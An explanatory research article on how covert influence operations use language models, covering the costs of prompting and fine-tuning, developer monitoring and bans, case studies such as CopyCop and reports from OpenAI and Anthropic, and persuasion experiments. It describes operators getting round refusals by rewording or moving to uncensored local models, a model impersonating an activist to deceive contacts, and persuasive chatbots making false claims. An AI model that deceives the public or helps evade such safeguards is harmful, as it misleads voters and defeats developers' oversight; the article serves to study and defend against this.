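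Fine-tuning still has an advantage where prompting works poorly, as when Paschalides and colleagues tried to use prompts to separate progressive-left from centrist models. Fine-tuning may also make a model more persuasive, which would make each post more valuable but wouldn't reduce its cost.

Musser's own calculation compared a fine-tuned open-weight model with a hosted model, assuming that 85% of drafts from each were usable. In this comparison, fine-tuning saves money only because the operator avoids bans. Musser assumed that the developer detects one draft in 1,000 and that each detection takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. Bans then add about 0.7 cents to every draft, so the operator recovers $600 after some 88,000 drafts. The full calculation, which covers the whole range of wages and penalties, gives about 130,000 drafts, with a 95%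 range from 38,000 to 420,000. Another of Musser's scenarios gives 250,000.

This comparison is out of date because it assumes that an operator must fine-tune an open-weight model to match a hosted one. Olejnik's models stayed in character without fine-tuning. If a prompted open-weight model is good enough, the operator can avoid the bans without spending the $600, and fine-tuning is worthwhile only if it improves the drafts enough to justify its cost.

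### Monitoring and custom models

How much the threat of bans deters an operator depends on the alternatives to the model. Musser found that if human writers were the only alternative, a detection rate below 0.1% per draft would hardly matter. If three-quarters of drafts were usable, the rate would have to reach about 4% (95% range 0.9% to 12%) before the operator gave up on the model. In a summary for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Musser writes that a 10% chance of detection on every draft could wipe out the entire $3 million saving if each ban took about an hour to get around. Musser considers that rate extremely hard to achieve in practice.

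Monitoring is much less useful once a decent open-weight model is available. Suppose 90% of the hosted model's drafts are usable and 81% of the open model's. At 9 cents a draft, a usable post costs 10 cents with the hosted model and 11.1 cents with the open one. If each ban costs the operator $6.84, one ban every 700 or so drafts cancels that difference. If bans are more frequent than that, the operator switches to the open model, and stricter monitoring adds no further cost. For two reasonably good models with about this gap between them, Musser estimated that even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts.

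These figures probably understate the deterrent for anyone who depends on secrecy. Musser's penalty covers the time needed to open a new account, but a developer can also publish its findings, as OpenAI did with the Russian and Iranian campaigns. Being named publicly may hurt a covert campaign far more than losing two hours of a junior employee's time. Olejnik expects serious covert operators to prefer local models for this reason, although some still use hosted ones.

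Training a model from scratch is much harder to justify. Musser assumed that a custom model would cost $4.6 million, an estimate of GPT-3's training cost, and that all of its drafts would be usable, compared with 85% for a model fine-tuned for $600. In the running example, the custom model saves about 1.6 cents per post over the fine-tuned one and pays for itself after about 290 million posts. Musser's full calculation puts the break-even point at 410 million posts, with a 95% range from 82 million to 1.1 billion.

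By comparison, Musser estimated from data Twitter released between 2018 and 2021 that the most prolific states, Serbia and Saudi Arabia, each posted about 17 million tweets through covert accounts. One study attributes 448 million fabricated comments a year to the Chinese government, but the work is spread across many officials, and no single office would recover the cost of training. A better free model might also appear before the custom model paid for itself.

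Musser allowed one exception, a custom model that needed no human help, even to choose which posts to answer. It would pay for itself after about 10.7 million posts, because it would eliminate the entire wage bill. But this assumes that no freely downloadable model can do the same. If one can, there is again little reason to spend millions on a private model.

### What newer prices change

Generating text is now so cheap that its price hardly affects the result. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, calculates that GPT-4.1 costs about a fifteenth as much per word of output as GPT-4 did in early 2023, while performing comparably on many tests. At that rate, a short post costs about 0.03 cents to generate. The next table repeats the earlier example with this price, still assuming that a human-written post costs 40 cents.

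| Usable share | Cost per usable post if a draft costs 1 cent to generate | If it costs 0.03 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.0 cents | 40.2 cents |
| 25% | 36.0 cents | 32.1 cents |
| 50% | 18.0 cents | 16.1 cents |
| 75% | 12.0 cents | 10.7 cents |
| 95% | 9.5 cents | 8.5 cents |

Cutting the price of generation by 97% lowers the break-even share from 22.5% to about 20%. Further price cuts can't lower it much more, because a person still has to read every draft.

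*Tailored Truths* (2025) gives a more recent wage figure, citing a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that workers at Russian troll farms earn $660 a month for writing 100 comments a day. That is 22 cents a comment if they never take a day off, or 30 cents if they work 22 days a month, both below Musser's average of 44 cents. Lower wages reduce the cost of reviewing as well as writing, so the break-even share doesn't change, but there is less to save. If three-quarters of drafts are usable and reviewing is five times as fast as writing, the saving on 10 million posts is $1.6 million to $2.2 million.

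For longer texts, too, most of the remaining cost is labour. Williams and colleagues priced ten news articles a day at about $4,500 a month from a Chinese content firm, 30 cents a month from a hosted model and $9 a month from an open-weight model on rented hardware. At Huang and colleagues' 2026 prices of 0.13 to 4.34 cents per article, depending on the model, generating the same number would cost between 39 cents and $13 a month. None of these model prices includes checking the articles. If someone on $6 an hour spends ten minutes on each, checking adds $300 a month, which is a thousand times the hosted model's price but still far less than the content firm's.

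Small models have also improved quickly. Puri used test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold within a year. Puri then simulated the computing needs of several harmful campaigns, including networks of fake accounts spreading disinformation, and found that nearly all of them could run on consumer-grade hardware. Puri acknowledges that test scores are an imperfect guide to usefulness, and the simulation measured computing power, not the quality of the posts. Still, the trend strengthens the case for prompting a free model rather than training one.

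Replacing the human reviewer with a second model would save more. If the second model reviews a draft for about the same price as the first writes it, each draft costs around 0.06 cents in total. Even if only one draft in a hundred were usable, a finished post would cost 6 cents. Olejnik's experiment had an automatic judge that could do the reviewing, but nobody has checked whether it would keep the usable drafts.

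Mistakes that slip through also harm the operation, and the formula leaves out this harm. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that in 2023 posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because nobody had read the text before posting it. An operator who only wants to drown out an unwelcome story may not mind such mistakes, and Musser thought full automation could already work for that purpose.

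### Accounts, distribution and attention

These savings apply only to producing the text. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts.

Opening an account is cheap in most countries. Most platforms send a code to a phone number before they activate an account, and a grey market sells access to such numbers. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) covers a year of prices in this market. One verification cost $0.26 on average in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, but $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers face identity checks. The worldwide average was $0.10 for X and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

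The account cost per post is the account's price divided by the number of posts it makes before the platform removes it. A ten-cent account that lasts for 100 posts adds 0.1 cents to each, three times the cost of generating the text. An account removed after one post adds 10 cents, more than the human reviewer costs. A new account also has no followers or history, so the operator still has to find it an audience.

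Operators can also buy fake engagement. According to an earlier study that the University of Cambridge cites, about €10 bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments in 2022. That is around five cents per comment, including posting. Buying crude comments in bulk was therefore already cheaper than having a troll farm write them, at 22 to 44 cents each. A language model saves the most on text that has to fit a particular conversation or character.

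Getting people's attention costs far more than generating text. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) uses simulations to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48–$74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. *Tailored Truths* estimates that generating an entire debate with one person costs less than half a cent, so even a thousand debates would cost under $5. Most of the $48 must therefore go on getting people to talk to the chatbot. Traditional campaigning is also much easier to expand, because buying more advertising is easier than finding more people willing to talk politics with a chatbot.

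At these prices, fine-tuning that only reduces wasted drafts saves a negligible part of the cost of persuading someone. If a fine-tuned model instead persuaded 10% more people in the same number of conversations, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $48 to about $44. That saving of more than $4 per voter is nearly the cost of generating the text of a thousand debates.

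## What have real influence operations done with language models?

Operators have used language models mainly for routine work, such as rewriting news articles, translating, writing short posts and drafting reports to their superiors. They have done nearly all of it by prompting. One Russian operator talked about fine-tuning a model on state media, but there is no good evidence that it happened. The campaigns that reached large audiences relied on radio stations, established news sites or social media accounts that already had followers.

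### From copied articles to rewritten ones

A Russian propaganda network ran DCWeekly, which posed as an American news site with invented journalists. At first, the site copied much of its content from far-right or state-run outlets with little editing, according to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*. In September 2023 its articles began to use original wording, and some contained fragments of the operators' instructions to GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model. The BBC and Clemson University exposed the site three months later.

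A team led by Morgan Wack at Clemson examined nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after the change. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output doubled. The researchers also surveyed 880 American adults and found that the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators had taken many of the earlier articles from other propaganda outlets, so these were a reasonable standard for the model to match.

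The doubling in articles is harder to interpret. Wack's team studied a single site, whose operators may have gained money or staff around the time they adopted the model, and the extra articles may not have doubled its readership. But rewriting an article makes it harder to trace than copying it, and lets the operator add a slant to a neutral report.

DCWeekly belonged to a larger network of fake American, British and French news outlets, which the security company Recorded Future identified in March 2024 and named CopyCop. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), the operators took articles from mainstream media and prompted a model to translate them, adapt them to particular audiences and add political bias. The model most likely came from OpenAI, according to a news article in the AI Incident Database. Recorded Future's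 *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) reports that by June the network had added over 120 websites and turned to the American elections.

CopyCop grew faster in 2025. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 new sites by September, including the network's first in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. Recorded Future thinks that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Investigators also call the network Storm-1516.

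Most of the machine-written articles seem meant to make the sites look real. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans, 29 had published only rewritten news by the time of the investigation. The other six had carried the network's original stories or appeared on social media. People at the think tank, and sometimes Dougan, probably prepared the original stories, which included forged documents and fake interviews with whistleblowers. Pro-Russian influencers then spread them.

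Recorded Future considers CopyCop's impact significant and reports that its targeted stories regularly get high engagement from real users. That engagement was with the stories the influencers promoted, so it is little evidence of how many people read the thousands of rewritten articles published alongside them.

### Did the network train its own model?

CopyCop's operators have almost certainly stopped relying on hosted models alone. A server with links to Dougan had a login page for software for chatting with privately run models. French television filmed a computer script of Dougan's that called such a model, and he said in the same interview that the network didn't rely on Western companies' services. The Washington Post and the US Treasury both reported that the GRU helped pay for the hardware.

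The evidence about which model they run is weaker. In February 2025 one of the sites published an article in which text from the model put its knowledge cutoff at January 2023. Recorded Future's closest match was an uncensored version of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, with a cutoff of March 2023. Models often get their cutoff wrong, but Dougan had also mentioned an uncensored Llama model in public, which makes the identification more plausible.

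Recorded Future's blog post about the same investigation, *Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, describes the models as "fine-tuned on Russian state media sources". The full report doesn't establish this. It quotes Dougan complaining at a Moscow roundtable in January 2025 that no existing model was very good at amplifying Russian news. Dougan also said there that he had asked TASS, a state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on. His remarks show that he wanted to do this, but not that TASS agreed, that anyone carried out the training or that the sites used the result.

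The report's two candidates for the model are uncensored versions that anyone can obtain. Their makers fine-tuned them to stop them refusing requests, not to give them Russian views. The blog post may have confused these two kinds of fine-tuning.

French researchers have since found more direct evidence of how the articles got their slant. Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025. They used another model to search for text that the operators had probably not meant to publish. It flagged 238 articles, about 9% of the total, on 50 of the sites:

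- 115 contained the model's comments on its task or source material.
- 81 contained an invented identity, typically an expert with decades of experience. Most of these came from one site.
- 42 contained stray English.

These counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgments.

One article ended with the model's report on how it had followed a list of ten instructions. The operators had told it to rewrite a source article in French, avoid mentioning other media, condemn the French and Ukrainian presidents and speak well of Vladimir Putin. They had also told it to dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned any. According to the report, the source mentioned none, but the model had added an economic criticism anyway.

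The rest of the collection fits these instructions. Icard and colleagues compared the collection with 2,385 articles by human journalists from the same period. On average, 32% of the sentences in the journalists' articles contained quotations, compared with 11% in the propaganda, as expected from a model told to leave out other media. The propaganda was also more negative, increasingly so towards the end of each article. One story about stolen luxury bicycles turned into a complaint that Emmanuel Macron's government had made a critical economic situation worse.

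The two collections differ in purpose and authorship as well as in instructions, so the comparison can't prove that the list caused the differences. The full list also appears in only one article. This evidence for prompting is still stronger than any yet published for fine-tuning. An operator whose model already produced pro-Moscow text would have less reason to tell it to praise Putin, though an operator could use both fine-tuning and prompting.

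Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model by having seven open-weight models rewrite the articles. The idea behind this test is that a model changes machine-written text less than human text, because machine-written text already resembles what it would produce. They scored each rewrite as

similarity = 1 − (character changes needed to turn one text into the other ÷ length of the longer text).

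If it takes 300 changes to turn a 1,000-character article into its rewrite, and the rewrite is no longer than the original, the similarity is 0.7.

All three Llama models that Recorded Future suspected the operators of using changed the propaganda less than the journalism. So did Mistral and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. The difference was largest for Mistral. Of the remaining two models tested, one showed no significant difference and one showed the opposite. The operators could therefore have used Llama 3, but the test doesn't rule out other models, and they may have used more than one. It also can't show whether someone had given a Llama model extra political training.

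Running an uncensored model may have made the network's articles sloppier. Recorded Future notes that removing a model's guardrails can make it worse at following instructions, and some of the sites published the model's requests for clarification instead of articles. But DCWeekly had left instructions in its articles while using a hosted model. In both cases, nobody seems to have read the text before publishing it.

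### What models did in operations on hosted services

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish accounts of influence operations they find among their customers. Both use the Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation's material spreads, though the scale doesn't measure whether anyone believes it. Ratings run from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. Category 4 includes operations that break into mainstream media.

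The table compares ten cases that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026. The ChatGPT cases come from three OpenAI reports published that year, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, and from coverage of the October report on Russia and Iran. The Claude cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

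| Operation | What the model did | What people did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs (ChatGPT) | Wrote comments, made and edited images | Posted them from fake accounts | 1 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya (Claude) | Wrote tweets in batches of 50 | Chose topics, arguments and hashtags | 1 |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites (Claude) | Wrote and rewrote articles in about 20 languages | Set up the sites and more than 300 X accounts | 2 |
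| Invented news for rural Bangladesh (Claude) | Wrote headlines, stories and image descriptions | Built software to turn them into videos | 3 |
| Russian promotion of a supposed expert institute (ChatGPT) | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Ran a website with copied articles | Low 3 |
| Rybar, a Russian media network (ChatGPT) | Wrote and translated posts and comments | Supplied accounts with large followings | High 3 |
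| Pro-Russian articles in Africa (ChatGPT) | Wrote articles and Facebook posts | Invented an academic author and placed the articles on news sites | Low 4 |
| Radio station in the Central African Republic (Claude) | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | Supplied the talking points and broadcast the material | 4 |
| Iranian fake journalists (ChatGPT) | Supported the invented reporters' work | Pitched articles to news outlets | 4 |
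| Russian research centre in Latin America (ChatGPT) | Mostly wrote reports to superiors | Recruited local staff and planted stories | 5 |

The Latin American operation reached the highest category with the least machine-written propaganda. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operation was the first in Category 5 that OpenAI had disrupted, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators make campaign material with its models. Antoniuk reports that local employees, apparently unaware that they worked for Russians, wrote much of what the centre published. The operators did use ChatGPT for some forgeries, including fake leaked documents. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (2026), they also impersonated officials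 and tricked schools into holding events that they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

The supposed expert institute relied even less on AI for its main content. It claimed to be based in Israel, and its index of national sovereignty was favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, publishing some under the wrong author's name.

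The Bangladeshi operation came closest to full automation. One person used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. Another program was meant to schedule the finished videos up to a month ahead. The stories supported the Awami League, a party then out of power, but Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic had no evidence that they spread further.

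Several operators used Claude to set up and manage their operations. At the Central African station, the Russian-speaking organiser had it write contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The organiser also scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or dismiss. This work would otherwise require experienced office staff, and it doesn't show up in the published content.

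In one unusual case, people linked to an Iranian opposition movement in exile used the model to talk directly to their targets. They had it read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then pose as him in political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to a machine-assisted account. The operation as a whole reached Category 2, but that rating is based on public spread, so it is a poor measure of private conversations with a few chosen people.

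Anthropic doesn't describe any operator fine-tuning a model in its nine influence cases. Some operators got a similar effect by saving their political doctrine in files and loading the files into each session. Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and the person running it reused one such file across hundreds of sessions. Instructions last only while they are in the model's context, but reloading them from a file largely removes this drawback.

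A permanently slanted model would have hindered the French agency, which switched political sides depending on who was paying and sometimes had Claude rewrite the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The agency published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response.

The models refused some requests. One operator asked Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants in order to provoke action by the security forces. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the accusations to anonymous sources instead. In Malaysia, Claude identified a dossier as political defamation, and the operator negotiated milder wording. When the model marked a Russian state-media worker's claims as unverified, the worker told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. The refusals led the operators to change their requests, but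 the operations ended only when the companies closed the accounts.

### Where the audience came from

The clearest evidence comes from seven tweets that a user linked to Rybar generated with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI attributes the difference in views mainly to the number of followers, since the same model wrote both tweets from the same prompt.

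Follower counts may not explain the whole difference in views. The larger account had about one view for every four followers and the smaller one about one for every 15, so the first tweet also got more views per follower. Its wording may have been better, or X may have recommended it more widely. But this gap per follower accounts for only a small part of the difference, and the operator could not have produced the rest by asking for better text.

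Among Anthropic's cases, state media reached the widest real audiences, through channels including FM radio, satellite radio and television. Russian state outlets used Claude as extra editorial help, turning news and official statements into articles, captions and scripts for channels that already had audiences. Reach still varied. One Telegram post matching text from Claude had about 2,000 views, and Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output had passed through Claude.

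Huo reports that placing stories in established media also worked better than posting from fake accounts in the campaigns OpenAI described in October. A news outlet gives a story readers and some of the outlet's own credibility. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles. OpenAI rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

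Posting in bulk has a poor record of attracting engagement. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. These are the operators' own figures, and they had good reason to make the work sound successful. The posts may still have helped bury critics' messages or intimidate dissidents, since neither requires much engagement.

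Most of the content Anthropic found across its nine cases also drew little or no real engagement. This is partly because the companies sometimes close accounts before an operation has had time to find an audience, so some of these campaigns might have done better if left alone. But Anthropic chose to publish its most notable cases, and typical ones may have been less ambitious.

The record therefore gives much more reason for alarm about the volume of propaganda than about its effects. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly concludes that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they change public opinion. Even a Category 5 rating shows only that a story spread widely, so finding out whether it changed opinions would require measuring them among the people it reached.

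### What developers cannot see

Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models on their own computers, so the public record undercounts local use. Suppose ten operations use hosted models and ten run their own. If developers catch five of the hosted operations and outside researchers catch one of the local ones, hosted use will look five times as common as local use, even though the two are equally common.

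In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI learned only from this request that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. It then found the campaign's hashtag and matching cartoons on several platforms. None of this content appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

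The user's other reports described at least hundreds of staff and a system built largely around locally run models. Teams in one province said they had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI could not verify this, but it matched some of the tactics in the reports to real activity online. If the user had written the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would probably not have known about any of it.

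Developers also miss things on their own services. A request to translate an article or tidy up a paragraph looks the same whether it comes from a student or a propagandist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of harmful activity is ambiguous in this way. Tips from outside can help developers find some of what they miss. Anthropic found the Central African operation after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary organisation that had founded the radio station. It found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

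Developers depend on other people's data to track text after it leaves their service. Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once the operation goes live. Social media companies can see the accounts and posts, but they usually can't tell which model wrote the text, or whether a model wrote it at all.

Researchers looking for local use of language models largely have to rely on operators' mistakes. They learned about CopyCop's models from careless text, exposed servers and Dougan's statements. A more careful operator would leave fewer clues, and Icard and colleagues point out that the absence of leaked instructions doesn't prove that a person wrote an article. Fine-tuning would be even harder to detect from outside, because a slant in the text could come from training, a prompt or a human editor.

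The gap probably affects estimates of how many operations use AI more than estimates of how many reach a large audience, since outsiders can still observe local operators' accounts and websites. But outsiders can notice a popular story without recognising that a foreign government planted it, as happened with some of the Latin American campaigns.

### Do covert operators avoid hosted models?

Olejnik expected serious covert operators to prefer local models, and the evidence only partly supports this. CopyCop moved toward local models, and the Chinese police reports describe the same preference. But people working for or with the Russian, Iranian and Emirati states all used Claude or ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Russian and Iranian operators had to disguise their locations to use services whose providers could monitor them.

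Exposure did not always keep operators away. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned to OpenAI's models a year after OpenAI had exposed it. Perhaps its managers thought another ban would do them little harm, or they needed the quality and convenience of a hosted model. A commercial contractor may also worry less about being named than the government that hired it does.

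Many operators combine services. The Stop News team used other companies' tools to make videos. The person behind the pro-Russian articles in Africa used both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and the Chinese police user sent reports to ChatGPT while colleagues reportedly ran local models for other work. Mixing hosted and local models loses much of the secrecy that local models offer, because an operator who generates every post privately can still reveal the whole campaign by asking a hosted model to edit a memo about it.

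Operators may run models locally mainly for reasons other than secrecy. Dougan publicly complained that Western models had the wrong political bias. For an operator in China, a Chinese open-weight model may be the easiest to get. But in June 2026 OpenAI reported that two groups of Chinese operators had used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy, and it could not determine why they had not chosen a Chinese model.

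Several state-backed operators in these cases used hosted models, which refutes the claim that serious operators always avoid them. But the cases can't show what most operators prefer, because reports from OpenAI and Anthropic cover almost exclusively people who used their services at least once. An operator who carefully followed Olejnik's reasoning would never appear in these reports.

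## Does the propaganda change what people believe?

In paid experiments, people who read a machine-written article or argue with a persuasive chatbot often move towards its view, and part of the change can last at least a month. The effect seems to be much smaller in everyday use, because people rarely have the long political conversations that researchers arrange.

### Articles compared with real propaganda

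Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles by GPT-3 with articles by working propagandists. They took six short articles from covert campaigns that were probably aligned with Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They summarized each original in one sentence, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person gave an opinion on four of the claims without reading an article, then read articles on the other two topics and gave an opinion on those claims.

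Without an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claims. Agreement rose to 43.5% after a GPT-3 article and to 47.4% after an original propaganda article. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles failed to make the intended point. Without those two, agreement after a GPT-3 article was 45.6%, no longer significantly below the original propaganda. If making the intended point is enough to count as usable, 89% of the GPT-3 drafts were usable. That is far above the roughly 25% that Musser estimated an operator needs to break even, although his estimate was for short posts.

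The researchers also report 52.7% for an operator who improves the instructions and keeps only the best of three articles on each topic. This is probably too high, because they used the survey results to pick the best articles. Some of those articles will have scored well by chance, and an operator would have to choose without seeing the results.

GPT-3's articles could therefore be roughly as persuasive as the original propaganda, and Wack's team later found a similar result for DCWeekly's machine-written articles in *Generative propaganda*. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much either kind changes people's politics. Probably few Americans had a settled view on Saudi funding for the wall, and readers answered right after finishing an article that asserted it. The original propaganda was not a high standard either, since only 38.7% of its readers found it trustworthy.

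### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant had a text conversation with one of 19 models, ranging from very small open-weight ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers calculated

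persuasive effect = average rating after a persuasive conversation − average rating in a control group that had none.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model (about ten points versus seven). Most of the operations that OpenAI and Anthropic exposed were publishing articles and posts, so the seven-point figure is the better guide to what those operators could achieve, and it applies only to readers who finish the text.

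The table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama models on persuasive conversations | 0.26 (possibly chance) |
| Choosing the Llama models' replies with a scoring model | 2.32 |
| Doing the same for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling a model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.59 |
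| Adapting the arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

In the simplest kind of fine-tuning, the researchers trained Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. The models became more accurate but not measurably more persuasive. Adding a second model did increase persuasion. It predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion, so that the chatbot could send the most promising one. With this help, the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about six points to nine, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

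In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concludes that fine-tuning can make even a tiny model that anyone can download as convincing as a huge commercial one. That is true of the whole system, which paired the small model with a scoring model. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o trained on some 56,000 conversations in which the researchers had measured people's opinions. A lone enthusiast would struggle to collect such data, but a state or a large marketing firm could, and would then no longer need a leading model to write the replies.

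Prompting increased persuasion about as much as the scoring model did, without extra training. The researchers tested eight sets of instructions based on theories of persuasion, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. The best one told the model to provide facts and evidence, and was 27% more persuasive than asking it to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight sets, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

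This advice does not suit every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four commercial models in an American survey. It made little difference to three of them and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. GPT-4.1 won over 17.1% of participants when simply asked to persuade, and 12.7% when told to rely on information.

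### Persuasion and accuracy

Models that made more factual claims also got more of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The scoring model also lowered the Llama models' accuracy by about two points.

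The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. In one test, researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, and it made more false claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones. An operator who wants only to persuade may therefore spread falsehoods without asking for any.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training they had tested. Such a chatbot would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with it. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

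These effects partly fade. When researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again a month later, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### Campaign advertisements and expert debaters

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how much persuasion made by people shifts opinion. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real political advertising. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Others discussed the subject with a chatbot. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots shifted 13.6% of people and an advertisement about 5.9%, although the researchers had to estimate the advertisement's effect from an earlier study.

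The chatbots wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation, so people probably spent much longer with them than with the video, and some of the chatbots' advantage may come from that extra time. This doesn't matter once someone is already talking to a chatbot, but a campaign would first have to get people to spend the extra time.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes a tougher comparison, between models and human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending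 on the group of persuaders.

The models had an advantage mostly because they wrote more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent two further sessions practising against the models. This fits the earlier finding about checkable claims. It also limits what the result means for influence operations, because social media posts are short and a model that writes 50-word posts loses most of its advantage over a skilled human.

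In another of the experiments, participants could donate real money to Save the Children. The models raised more than three times as much as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. These conversations therefore affect what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire, at least when the charity is popular and the people have agreed to chat.

### Can models make people believe false things?

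Many political opinions are neither true nor false, and people could be better at resisting false claims than opinions they dislike. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only those who put its likelihood between 25% and 75%. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, chosen at random. In three of the four studies, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence.

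The table shows the average change in belief (on a scale from 0 to 100) in the first three studies, and how many of the chatbot's main factual claims were false.

| Study and model | Rise when promoting | Fall when debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with its guardrails removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
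| 3. Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.55 | 10.98 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

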